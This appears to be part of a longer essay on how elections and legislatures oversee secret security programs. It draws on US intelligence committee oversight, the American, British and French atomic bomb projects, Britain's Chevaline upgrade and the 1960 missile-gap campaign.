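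Congress has created ways to learn about problems from inside the agencies without the public being told. Since 1989, an independent inspector general at the CIA has had to tell the intelligence committees about significant problems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. A 1998 law also lets intelligence employees take urgent concerns to those committees through an inspector general. But both arrangements depend on someone inside thinking that something is wrong, and Tern's engineers may all consider the firing rule sensible.

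Otherwise, Congress usually relies on the press. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as a response to something going badly wrong in the executive branch, usually after it has made the news. The subcommittees responsible for the CIA largely trusted it to regulate itself until newspapers reported in the 1970s that it had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Congress investigated, then set up a permanent intelligence committee in the Senate in 1976 and another in the House in 1977. These committees began the routine monitoring that McCubbins and Schwartz call police-patrol oversight.

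### How much the intelligence committees do

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, argues that congressional oversight of them is weak because voters don't reward it. She made the case with Julie Quinn in "Congressional Intelligence Oversight: The Electoral Disconnection" (2010) and again in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), which draws on interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and staff, and compares the intelligence committees with committees in other policy areas. She counted the hearings of fifteen committees in five of the years between 1985 and 2005, and the intelligence committees held the fewest in all but one of those years.

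| | Intelligence | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005, open and closed | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Oversight 91, Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year in the Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Banking 161, Commerce 241 |
| Senate members who served ten years or more | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
| House members who served ten years or more | 5% | Armed Services 32%, Banking 23% |
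| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | −15% | Armed Services +59%, Banking about the same |

The bill counts are weak evidence, since the Senate Commerce Committee covers subjects from fishing to aviation, while the intelligence committee's main bill is a single annual authorization. Counting hearings is better but still misses a lot of oversight. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, studied two general oversight committees from 1999 to 2021 and found that the committees also relied on outside audits and staff reports. One House investigation, into a Facebook group where border agents joked about migrants' deaths, lasted two years and never led to a hearing. Selin and Moore conclude that Congress oversees the executive much more often than scholars had thought.

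Counting these other methods might make intelligence oversight look even worse, though. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies, is one of Congress's most useful tools. Zegart reports that for more than forty years, the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had kept the office from auditing the CIA. In 2010 Congress made such audits possible but let the director of national intelligence decide the office's role.

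Fewer hearings probably mean that Congress has less influence over agencies. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. The effect could be smaller for intelligence agencies, because the Senate Intelligence Committee holds most of its hearings in closed session (Senate Intelligence Committee 2009), where agencies have less to fear from bad publicity.

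Congress can also influence agencies without hearings. Regulation's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) argued that agencies learn what Congress wants because it gives bigger budgets to those that serve its members' constituents. But in intelligence, the legislators who know most about a program don't control its money. The intelligence committees authorize spending, but the appropriations committees provide the funds. The Senate subcommittee responsible for intelligence appropriations also handled the rest of the defence budget, which came to $636 billion in 2010. Senator Kit Bond said it usually took about twenty minutes to go through the entire intelligence bill.

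Agencies can take advantage of the split between the intelligence and appropriations committees. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV complained publicly about a classified program that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted to end, with support from both parties, but that the appropriations committees had kept going. The New York Times reported that the program was a satellite that could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather, and that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion.

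### Voters, secrecy or turf

Zegart thinks Congress has accepted these weaknesses mainly because fixing them wouldn't help its members win re-election. A member from Iowa learns about farming because farmers there organize, supply information and vote. No state depends on intelligence in the same way. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Members of the intelligence committees must also spend years learning a technical subject that they can't discuss with constituents. Bob Graham, who once chaired the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term there.

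In her view, that is also why the House limits how long members can serve on its intelligence committee, a rule it applies to very few others. Reformers defended the limits as a way to keep legislators from getting too close to the agencies. But Zegart points out that the House doesn't worry about this with the Armed Services Committee, and that term limits let members move on to committees that do more for their districts. The Senate abolished its limits in 2004, although its members still had little to gain electorally from intelligence work. This suggests that legislators can drop a bad rule even when they have an incentive to keep it, at least after a disaster as large as the September 11 attacks.

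The split over budgets looks more like a fight between committees. The Senate voted 73 to 24 against a proposal to give its intelligence committee power over appropriations. All but one of the appropriators opposed it, and the exception also sat on the intelligence committee. Appropriators have electoral reasons to guard their power, since they can direct money to their states. But voters' indifference to intelligence explains only why opposing the change did senators no political harm.

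The main rival explanation is that the executive controls what Congress learns. Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell in 2020 that legislators know only as much about intelligence as the executive chooses to tell them. The director of national intelligence had just cut back in-person briefings on foreign interference in that year's election. Spaulding (2008) describes Congress rewriting surveillance law while ordering an inquiry into what the government had been doing, which suggests that members voted before they understood the facts.

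Zegart replies that even if the executive told Congress everything immediately, oversight would barely improve, because members would lack the expertise to ask good questions and the budget power to act on the answers. She may be right about the first few years, but over time openness would also change the incentives. Contractors lobbied publicly for the F-22 fighter and senators could debate it on the Senate floor, but neither could do the same for a classified satellite. Secrecy is part of why voters and interest groups give intelligence so little attention, so her comparison between committees can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of that inattention.

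Oversight seems to improve when the public is watching. The Senate committee's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election produced five bipartisan reports, and Zegart calls it a widely recognised success. Complaints about oversight long predate the Bush administration's secrecy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Perspective on Congress's Oversight Function*, a Washington Post editorial found serious flaws in oversight twenty years before the 9/11 Commission called it dysfunctional.

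Public attention can also make the committees more partisan. In 2022 Zegart told Farrell that she hoped Mike Turner, the senior Republican on the House committee, would make it bipartisan again, as he had promised. In January 2023, the Republican speaker refused to reappoint two prominent Democrats to the committee. In January 2025 a later Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, removed Turner as chairman. Voters had no direct say in either decision. That October, the Trump administration briefed Republican senators on its attacks on suspected drug boats but did not invite Democrats, including Mark Warner, the party's most senior member on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

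### Who in Congress learns what

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities they expect to undertake. Agencies must also report illegal activities and significant failures. For a covert action, the president must sign a finding, a document explaining why the action matters to national security. If the matter is too urgent for advance notice, the president must tell Congress afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and legislators can easily interpret differently.

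| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The "Gang of Eight": party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both intelligence committees | Covert actions that the president considers too sensitive for the full committees |
| The intelligence committees | Other covert actions, intelligence programs and the classified budget |
| The defence appropriations subcommittees | The classified intelligence budget |
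| Other members of Congress | Total intelligence spending, and what their own committees learn |

Since 2010, the president has had to give the full committees at least a general description of a covert action that only the Gang of Eight knows about in detail. In Pozen's terms, this makes the secret shallower for the other committee members, who can now ask for more, but it doesn't change anything for voters.

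A weapon like Tern would fall under different rules, because it isn't a covert action. The Defense Department reports its most closely held programs to the defense committees. For a few of these programs, the secretary of defense may waive the normal report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. About eight people in Congress might then know that Tern existed. They would learn about the firing rule only if the briefing included it or one of them thought to ask.

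Even legislators with access may not use it. They have to read classified documents in a secure room, and few of their personal staff have clearances. One intelligence committee staffer told Zegart that fewer than half of the members came in to read the material. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance program, Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and wasn't allowed to consult his staff.

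More committees have a role than these rules suggest. Simon (2013) cites a 2006 count of fifteen committees, besides the two intelligence committees, that oversaw at least one intelligence-related agency. The Congressional Research Service reports an argument that this overlap is useful because it makes more members aware of classified activities. But each committee may see only its own part, and the overlap takes up much of officials' time. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security gave Congress more than 2,000 briefings, and answering members' questions took 66 years of staff time.

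Most voters also have no representative on the committee that is supposed to act for them. In 2007, the House Intelligence Committee included 20 of the House's 435 members, so more than 95% of districts had nobody on it. Voters in those districts could press their own representative to demand better oversight, but they couldn't vote out a committee member who had done the job badly. Only voters in that member's district could do that, and they had little way of knowing how well the member had done the job.

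A member of Congress who discovers something alarming in a secret program can't simply tell voters, because her chamber may punish her for revealing classified information, for example by taking away her committee seat. The Constitution protects her from prosecution for what she says on the floor, but few members have relied on this. Rockefeller criticised the satellite program without naming it or saying what it did. If not for the newspaper report, voters would have known only that he objected to an expensive program.

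### What legislators think voters would say

Voters may have some influence even over legislators who never tell them anything. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress consider "potential preferences", or how people who currently have no opinion would react if a future opponent or a journalist told them about a vote. A legislator may therefore reject a proposal that nobody has complained about. Anticipating voters' reactions in this way might also restrain an official in charge of a secret program.

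Arnold thought legislators worry most when voters could trace a bad result back to them. To do that, voters need to notice the result, connect it with something the government did, and see that their own representative helped to cause it. If Tern shot down an airliner, voters would notice and connect the accident with the government. But they would struggle to see their representative's part in it if the committee had approved the program in a closed meeting, or if the money had passed inside a large defence bill that nearly everyone supported.

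Officials also anticipate how Congress will react. Intelligence officers told Zegart about "the threat of the green felt table", meaning that the prospect of a hearing can stop them from proposing something. She accepts that this deterrent can be powerful. Because it looks from the outside like no oversight, her counts of hearings can't measure how often it works. Still, it seems unlikely that she found so few hearings because intimidated agencies gave the committees little to object to, since officials so often went around the intelligence committees to get their money.

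Fear of exposure can also make legislators avoid learning about a program. Anderson (2011), reviewing Zegart's book *Eyes on Spies*, points out that a member gets no public credit for good questions in a secret session but may share the blame if the program becomes a scandal. His example is Nancy Pelosi, who faced awkward questions about whether the CIA had told her it was waterboarding prisoners. He also cites anecdotal evidence that some members prefer briefings to be few, general and unrecorded. Such members are still responding to what voters might say, but in a way that makes the program less accountable.

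The president has the opposite incentive. Anderson argues that a president who plans something controversial should want congressional leaders to know about it in detail, because they will then find it harder to attack him if it goes wrong. Anderson thinks Leon Panetta, a former congressman who became CIA director in 2009, understood this well. Fuller briefings may improve decisions by giving legislators a chance to object in advance. But they can also leave voters without an opposition to turn to, as in the Tern example, where the opposition's leaders agreed to the firing rule in a confidential briefing.

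### Judging secrets later

Michael Colaresi is more optimistic. In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), he argues that democracies can keep secrets while they need them and still hold leaders accountable, as long as strong institutions bring the facts out later. These institutions are legislatures with real powers to investigate, freedom of information laws that cover national security, and a free press. Leaders who expect an investigation have a reason to avoid abusing secrecy. Citizens who know the truth will come out also have more reason to trust a leader who asks for money or soldiers but cannot explain everything.

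He supports this by comparing democracies that differ in these institutions. Those with stronger oversight tended to do better in international disputes, the opposite of what we would expect if oversight mainly helped the enemy. The finding matters because officials often say the country must choose between accountability and security. But countries with strong legislatures and a free press may differ from others in ways that also help them in disputes. The comparison also measures success in disputes rather than whether policy follows voters' wishes, so it is better evidence that oversight is compatible with security than that it gives voters control.

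The length of the delay also matters. The United States automatically declassifies many records after 25 years, with exceptions for the most sensitive. Under such a rule, a minister who approved Tern's firing rule at 55 would be 80 before the public read about it, and voters could no longer punish her in an election. She might still care about her reputation or her party's. An investigation that published its findings within three years would be more useful to voters but also more likely to reveal something an enemy could still use.

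Later disclosure also works only if the people who run the system allow it. The Senate and House committees can investigate a program only if they know it exists, and agencies hold most of the records. Colaresi's case is therefore strongest for countries that give overseers enforceable access to records. The American committees have some of this power, but the 9/11 Commission thought they needed more. It proposed either a single joint committee or stronger committees that controlled both authorization and appropriations. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress adopted neither.

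### Whether new leaders change the policy

Michael Glennon, a law professor who once worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doubts that the president, Congress or the courts control much of American security policy. *National Security and Double Government* (2014) borrows from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer who thought the British monarchy kept up appearances while the cabinet governed. Glennon argues that the three American institutions play the monarchy's part, while several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make most of the real decisions. He attributes these officials' power to their expertise, their longer tenure and politicians' fear of ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, rather than to a conspiracy.

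His main evidence is how little changed when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush in 2009. As a candidate, Obama had criticised much of Bush's security policy, but in office he kept the prison at Guantánamo Bay open, continued large-scale surveillance and greatly increased drone strikes. If a new president from the other party, with a clear mandate for change, left so much in place, elections probably don't influence these programs very strongly.

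But continuity has other explanations. Obama ordered the closure of Guantánamo in his first week, but Congress stopped him. In May 2009 the Senate voted 90 to 6 to deny him the money, when moving the prisoners to American soil was unpopular. In that case elected politicians kept the policy in place, perhaps because they feared losing the next election. Obama also faced many of the same threats as Bush, and a leader who learns more about a threat may sincerely change his mind. Voters can't easily tell whether he has learned something important or given in to his advisers, because the relevant information is secret.

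In his first week in office, Obama ordered the CIA to follow the army's rules on interrogation, which ruled out waterboarding. Congress later limited the bulk collection of phone records, but only after a leak in 2013. The public already knew about both practices when they were changed, so neither case shows that an election can change a program that is still secret.

The officials Glennon describes may also be less secure than he thought. In April 2025 President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who had been director of the National Security Agency for little more than a year. A president who is willing to replace agency heads can disrupt the continuity that Glennon describes. That strengthens the president's control over the agencies, but voters benefit only if they can find out how he uses it. If they give the other party control of Congress, that party can choose the committee chairs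 and issue subpoenas, which at least lets it ask, but only a handful of its members will know enough about the most sensitive programs to do so.

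## Weapons programs that voters did not know about

New leaders can change a secret program only if they find out about it in time. Four weapons programs show how hard that can be: the American, British and French atomic bombs, and Chevaline, a secret upgrade of the Polaris missiles on Britain's nuclear submarines. Each lasted through at least two national elections.

| Program | Elections during it | Elected officials who knew | When the public learned |
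|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb | 1942, 1944 | Roosevelt, Vice President Wallace and, from 1944, seven or eight congressional leaders | August 1945, after Hiroshima |
| British bomb | 1950, 1951 | Attlee and a small group of ministers | One sentence in Parliament in May 1948 |
| Chevaline | Two in 1974, one in 1979 | Prime ministers and a few senior colleagues | January 1980 |
| French bomb | 1951, 1956 | Some prime ministers and ministers | Before the first test in February 1960 |

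### Hiding the money from Congress

The US Army took over the Manhattan Project, the effort to build an atomic bomb, in 1942. At first the War Department paid for it with money Congress had approved for other things, but by 1944 the project needed too much for that. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, describes how Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers briefed three House leaders and four senators, including the Republican leaders of both chambers. The Army told Speaker Sam Rayburn where it would hide its requests in the spending bill. He and the other two House leaders then told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items.

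One of the items was $800 million for "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the money, read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she said officials telephoned one senator an hour before his briefing to invite him and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another senator, Elmer Thomas, wrote that he had never heard of nuclear fission before the meeting.

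Pry thinks historians have underrated Congress, because the project would have been impossible without these leaders. He quotes Vannevar Bush, a scientist who helped run the project and later argued that legislators don't need to be specialists, since successful politicians are good at judging whom to trust. Ordinary members trusted their leaders, and the leaders trusted Stimson. This may be a sensible way to approve an urgent project, but it is a poor way to supervise one, because members who didn't know what they had paid for couldn't tell if Stimson had trusted the wrong person.

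Some members of Congress became suspicious of the Manhattan Project. About 120,000 people worked on it, and constituents told their representatives about waste and expensive housing. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation unless the army told him more. Robert Patterson, deputy to Secretary of War Henry Stimson, met Engel and two friendlier colleagues, who suggested showing Engel how much the army had spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), expecting it to satisfy Engel for the time being.

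This was what McCubbins and Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight, and it partly worked, because Engel heard complaints and made officials respond. But people could complain only about what they could see, so Engel was arguing about the price of houses in Tennessee, not about whether to build the weapon or what to do with it.

### The president who didn't know

Voters re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that his administration was building an atomic bomb. The Republican leaders in Congress who knew had promised to keep it secret, so they couldn't campaign on it.

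The election nevertheless changed who would be in charge of the program. Vice President Henry Wallace had belonged to the small group that made broad policy on uranium, according to the Department of Energy. In 1944 the Democrats replaced him on the ticket with Harry Truman, a senator who had once tried to investigate the project until Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman didn't learn what the project was for even after he became vice president. He became president when Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, but didn't receive a full briefing until April 25. The briefing drew on Groves (1945), *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, in which the general who ran the project estimated that each bomb would be as powerful as 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. American aircraft dropped two of the bombs on Japan that August.

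Voters had helped select Truman, who decided whether to use the bomb. If they trusted his general judgment, they got what they voted for. But neither they nor the party that nominated him could have compared him with Wallace on this decision. When Truman became president in April 1945, he had less than four months before the bomb was used to learn about a project that had been running for years.

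British voters replaced Winston Churchill with Clement Attlee in July 1945, less than two weeks before Hiroshima. In *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945), Attlee issued an account of Britain's part in developing the bomb. Churchill had prepared the account before leaving office.

American legislators became much more active once they knew about the bomb. In October 1945, a House committee held one day of public hearings on a bill that could have left the military with a large role in atomic energy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how this angered many scientists. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) began longer hearings in November, and the following August Truman signed a law that gave control to a civilian commission. Legislators who had known nothing about the subject a year earlier were now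 deciding who would run it, so secrecy had probably done more to keep them out than a lack of interest or expertise. The end of the war also gave them more time and made it easier to challenge the army.

### Britain's own bomb

Churchill kept the wartime atomic bomb project secret from most of his government. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* recounts that in March 1944 the minister responsible for the project suggested telling the ministers in charge of the army, navy and air force, but Churchill refused. He had also signed an agreement about the bomb with Roosevelt at Quebec in 1943. According to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1954), he later told MPs that the subject had been too secret to reveal to them, so neither country had considered ratifying the agreement.

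In August 1946 Congress banned Americans from passing nuclear information to other countries, which strengthened the case for a British bomb. That October two of Attlee's economic ministers, Stafford Cripps and Hugh Dalton, who ran the country's finances as chancellor of the exchequer, argued that Britain couldn't afford the £30–40 million needed over five years for a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on having a bomb with a British flag on it, and he won. On January 8, 1947, Attlee and five other ministers authorized work on atomic weapons at the only meeting their committee held. The British Academy notes that Dalton and Cripps weren't on the committee.

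Parliament heard about Britain's work on atomic weapons in May 1948. An MP asked whether the country was making enough progress on modern weapons, and the defence minister replied that it was developing all types, "including atomic weapons". When the MP asked for more information, the minister said that giving it would not be in the public interest. Hansard (1948) records nothing further on the subject that day.

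In Pozen's terms, the minister's answer turned a deep secret into a shallow one. By the election of February 1950, anyone who followed Parliament could have known that Britain was building a bomb, but not how much it cost or when it would be ready. Hansard's *Atomic Bombs (Documents)* shows that when asked before the election to publish everything the government had issued on the subject, the minister could point to only one British document, a report on the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

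A candidate could still have opposed the bomb in principle. But the main opposition party was unlikely to, because Churchill had told the Commons in November 1945 that he assumed everyone agreed on making atomic bombs. Nobody contradicted him, according to History of Government's *What's the context* (2022). So the leaders of the two main parties gave voters no choice on the bomb. This would have been a problem even if the government had published the full cost. Labour entered the October 1951 election with other troubles, including a balance-of-payments crisis and a split that had driven three ministers to resign, according to *Cabinet Papers*.

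Churchill won that election, and by December he was exchanging notes with Edward Bridges, a senior civil servant, about how the government was financing the bomb, according to a list of documents from the British Academy. He had led the opposition for six years, had been prime minister when Britain first worked on the bomb, and supported building one. If he needed to ask about the money, other MPs probably knew even less. He continued the project, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

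### Chevaline's three elections

Chevaline equipped Polaris missiles with decoys and new warheads to get past the defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government began the work in the early 1970s. Labour won both elections in 1974 and continued it, first under Harold Wilson and then under James Callaghan. By the time the Conservatives returned to power in May 1979, voters had replaced the governing party twice without affecting the project, which most of them had never heard of.

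On January 24, 1980, the new defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons about Chevaline and its estimated cost of £1,000 million. A week later, he repeated the estimate to an MP and said that development was close to completion and spending had passed its peak (Hansard, 1980). By then, Parliament could no longer save much money by cancelling the program.

It was also too late for voters to punish most of the people responsible. Heath and Wilson no longer led their parties, and Callaghan had just lost an election in which Chevaline wasn't an issue. Pym refused to say how much the government had spent each year, because this might reveal the project's timetable. That may have been a good reason, but the yearly figures would also have shown how much each government had spent. In May a peer asked where the money had appeared in the budget, and a minister named a section of the defence estimates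 (Hansard, 1980). Parliament had therefore been approving the money for years as part of a larger sum.

In January 1982 Lord Jenkins of Putney asked when ministers had decided on Chevaline, which ministers they were and when Parliament had first heard of it. According to Hansard (1982), he also suggested that the original estimate had been less than £450 million. Prices in Britain roughly tripled between 1972 and 1980, so inflation could explain much of the later increase in cost, depending on when officials made that estimate. Jenkins's questions may have been partly rhetorical, but he had been arts minister in the Wilson government that continued Chevaline and was still asking who had chosen it.

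The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, reported on Chevaline in the 1981–82 session. According to Hansard, the defence ministry had given the committee a cost estimate of about £1,000 million the year before. The report was useful for judging how the ministry managed large projects, but it came about two years after Pym had described Chevaline as nearly complete. The committee is still asking for better information. The UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that the committee found the ministry's 2024–25 accounts insufficiently transparent about nuclear programs, which cost £10.9 billion that year, or 18% of the defence budget.

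The 1979 election may have helped to make Chevaline public. Labour had hidden the project from its own MPs, many of whom opposed nuclear weapons, so Francis Pym, a Conservative minister, had less to lose by revealing it than a Labour minister would have. If so, changing the party in power can make a secret program public even when voters don't know about it. But Pym's own party had started Chevaline, and he had other reasons to discuss nuclear weapons in January 1980, since the government was choosing a replacement for Polaris.

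He announced that choice, the American Trident missile, to the Commons in July 1980. Planning for it had also begun in secret under the previous government. Callaghan had raised Trident with President Carter in January 1979 and passed a secret study to Margaret Thatcher when she took office, according to *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a report by Scottish CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. But Parliament learned about Trident, which would cost between £4.5 billion and £5 billion over 15 years, before the government had spent most of the money. This gave opponents time to make it an election issue, which they had not had with Chevaline.

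### French officials and short governments

The ministers who made Britain's secret decisions at least stayed in office for years. France had more than twenty governments under the Fourth Republic, from 1946 to 1958, and some lasted only a few weeks. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, which Charles de Gaulle had set up in 1945, outlasted all of them.

Lawrence Scheinman's 1965 history argues that elected officials did not primarily determine French atomic policy, unlike their counterparts in the United States and Britain. According to a review in *Book Reviews*, unstable governments left the initiative to the appointed officials of the semi-autonomous atomic energy commission. *Political Designs* says the commission's leaders alone controlled the program until the early 1950s.

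The commission's technical choices made a bomb easier to build before any government had decided to build one. Li explains in *The Road to Self-Reliance of the First French Atomic Bomb* that the commission designed its civil program around natural uranium and plutonium because of the uranium it could mine, its reserves and its budget. This program indirectly provided enough plutonium for a weapon. Voters who supported nuclear electricity in 1952 were therefore also supporting, without being asked, an option to build a bomb.

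It is hard to say when France decided to build nuclear weapons. The CEA's timeline (2025) dates the start of the decision to 1954, when Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France set up an office for secret weapons studies. But the National Security Archive (2006) writes that France had made no such decision by the mid-1950s, and that Guy Mollet's government, which fell in 1957, had promised not to seek nuclear weapons. *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests* describes a decision in principle by Prime Minister Félix Gaillard in early 1958. All three accounts may be right, since governments can move towards a bomb in stages. But moving in stages would have made it harder for voters to tell which government was responsible, or whether Mollet's promise would stop the preparations.

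Scheinman's argument has limits, because politicians did intervene. The government removed the commission's scientific head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in April 1950, and the commission gradually lost its Communists and their sympathisers. *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* reports that the Communists were by then increasingly opposed to military uses of atomic energy. Gaillard also presented the commission's first five-year plan in 1952, long before he became prime minister. So elected politicians helped to choose the officials and pay for their work. *The creation of the atomic energy commisariat* finds that successive governments strengthened the commission whatever their party. They may have let officials lead because they approved of the officials' direction.

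De Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and confirmed Gaillard's decision, even as France replaced its constitution. The first test took place in the Sahara in February 1960. The law that created and funded a French nuclear strike force passed ten months later, as CVCE's *Die unterschiedlichen Standpunkte in der Atompolitik* records.

### Whether war explains the secrecy

Defenders of these programs could say that a country fighting for survival can't be expected to debate its most powerful weapon in public. Pry calls the circumstances of the Manhattan Project unique and doubts that today's more partisan Congress would show the same trust. In 1944, officials were already planning the laws they would propose to Congress after the war, because they accepted that they couldn't keep running the program the same way. The American case is therefore weak evidence of how a democracy behaves in peacetime.

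The other three programs, however, weren't part of a world war. Ministers approved the British bomb in 1947, when Britain was at peace, and Chevaline dates from the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes the Manhattan Project, with its hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress, as a template for later secret programs. During the Cold War, officials could point to a threat as serious as the one in 1944, but nobody knew when that threat would end.

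Soviet spies had penetrated the project, and by the end of the war Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress. The officials who kept Engel away didn't know about the spying. They also had reason to worry about Germany, and secrecy did keep the project hidden from the Germans. But the risk of informing an enemy is a weaker reason to keep information from legislators if the enemy can get it anyway.

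### Whether voters would have agreed

A stronger reply is that these programs did roughly what voters wanted. Nobody challenged Churchill when he said in 1945 that everyone agreed on making atomic bombs, and the governments that built the British and French bombs didn't later face a general revolt over them. If most people would have voted for the bomb anyway, secrecy did them little harm.

Voters control a policy only if it would have changed had they wanted something else. The British bomb may have suited most voters, but its approval by six ministers gives no reason to think that public opposition would have stopped it. Mollet's promise is a better test, because his government had publicly committed itself against nuclear weapons. France still had a commission with a plutonium program and an office for weapons studies, and within a year of his fall it had decided to build a bomb.

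Public support after a program comes to light is also hard to interpret, because people are judging a finished weapon, when the money is already spent and they know the project worked. Myrick's experiments suggest that they might then approve of a bomb program they would have hesitated to start. In France, people often describe the public as united behind the bomb, but Larrauri (2014) objects that this doesn't explain why presidents have monopolised the debate and treated public argument as irrelevant. If there was little debate, some of the people who seemed to agree may only have been silent.

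People can also support a weapon without supporting every upgrade to it. A British voter might have supported Polaris but preferred to spend the £1,000 million cost of its Chevaline upgrade on hospitals. When the government finally disclosed that figure, one MP asked why it was spending more on nuclear weapons while cutting social services, according to Hansard (1980). The question would have been more useful in 1974, before most of the money was spent.

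### The programs missing from this list

These four histories can't show how often elections fail to control secret programs, because they aren't a random sample. They are well known in part because each program stayed at least partly secret through an election and then produced a weapon. Even among the atomic programs of the Second World War, only the American one succeeded, as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) points out.

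Suppose officials consider 100 secret programs, drop 40 because they fear how voters would react, and carry out the other 60. A historian who studies only those 60 may conclude that voters had no influence, although fear of their reaction stopped the other 40. Officials rarely write down that they dropped an idea because it would look terrible in a newspaper, so this influence is easy to miss.

Including other missing programs might make elections look like a weaker constraint. Some are still secret, so historians can't count how many elections those programs have survived. Statecraft reports that about a third of even the Manhattan Project's official history is still classified. Wellerstein spent a decade researching the history of American nuclear secrecy in dozens of archival collections, and *Documents from Restricted Data* describes that history as vast and "still-secret".

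The four cases are also similar. All concern nuclear weapons, which senior politicians in more than one party wanted, and three began within a few years of each other. A secret program that divided the main parties might have leaked sooner or ended after an election.

Still, even one case is enough to disprove the claim that elections always control such programs, and control failed in different ways. American voters didn't know there was anything to decide. British voters could have known about the bomb program after 1948, but neither main party offered to stop it. French voters would have struggled to tell who was responsible. Britain's later Chevaline program became public when it was nearly finished. Publishing more would probably have helped most with the American bomb and Chevaline. It would have made less difference to British voters in 1950, who also needed a party that opposed the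 program.

A fairer test would start with every secret program officials proposed in a given year, including the ones they dropped, and compare those proposed shortly before an election with the rest. Only someone with access to the classified files could draw up that list.

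## Security programs that became public issues

In five American cases between 1960 and 2015, voters knew at least something about a security program while officials could still change it. Elections therefore had a better chance of controlling these programs than they had with the secret bombs. Policy changed in most of the cases, but seldom because voters chose one candidate over another.

### A campaign about missiles that didn't exist

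In the televised debates of 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range missiles than the United States. Democrats called this the missile gap and blamed the Republican administration, in which Kennedy's opponent, Richard Nixon, was vice president. But the Soviets had only four such missiles in 1961, according to the historians in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

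Kennedy had official figures to rely on. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 missiles within three years of fielding their first. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that by early 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have only 36 by the end of the year. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, kept its estimate higher, and someone leaked its figures to the press. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to tell senators the latest estimate, Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12, the number of missiles the United States had. The next day's New York Times reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead.

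According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, photographs from U-2 spy planes had already disproved the missile gap, but the Eisenhower administration couldn't publish the proof without exposing its spying. The evidence was probably weaker than that. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the planes couldn't photograph the whole Soviet Union and that the agencies had definitive proof only in late 1961. The first American spy satellite was flying in August 1960, but it didn't produce much useful imagery until December, a month after the election, according to *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson*, a CIA history of its briefings for candidates. If President Eisenhower had published everything, voters would have seen his own agencies arguing over incomplete evidence, but that would still have been better than hearing mainly the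 side that was leaked.

Secrecy also distorted the debate about Cuba. In October, Kennedy's staff called for helping Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Nixon knew the CIA was already planning this, but in the final debate he attacked the idea as dangerously irresponsible. He later wrote that he had to take the opposite position to protect the plan. Voters who opposed intervention would have heard Nixon agree with them while his own administration prepared to intervene. In later campaigns, the CIA has usually waited until after the election to brief candidates on covert action, which keeps them from revealing a program by accident but also from campaigning on it.

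Kennedy won narrowly, and within a few weeks of taking office his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that the missile gap was in America's favour. In an interview for WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled telling reporters this at a meeting he thought was off the record. Republicans then asked, perhaps jokingly, for a new election.

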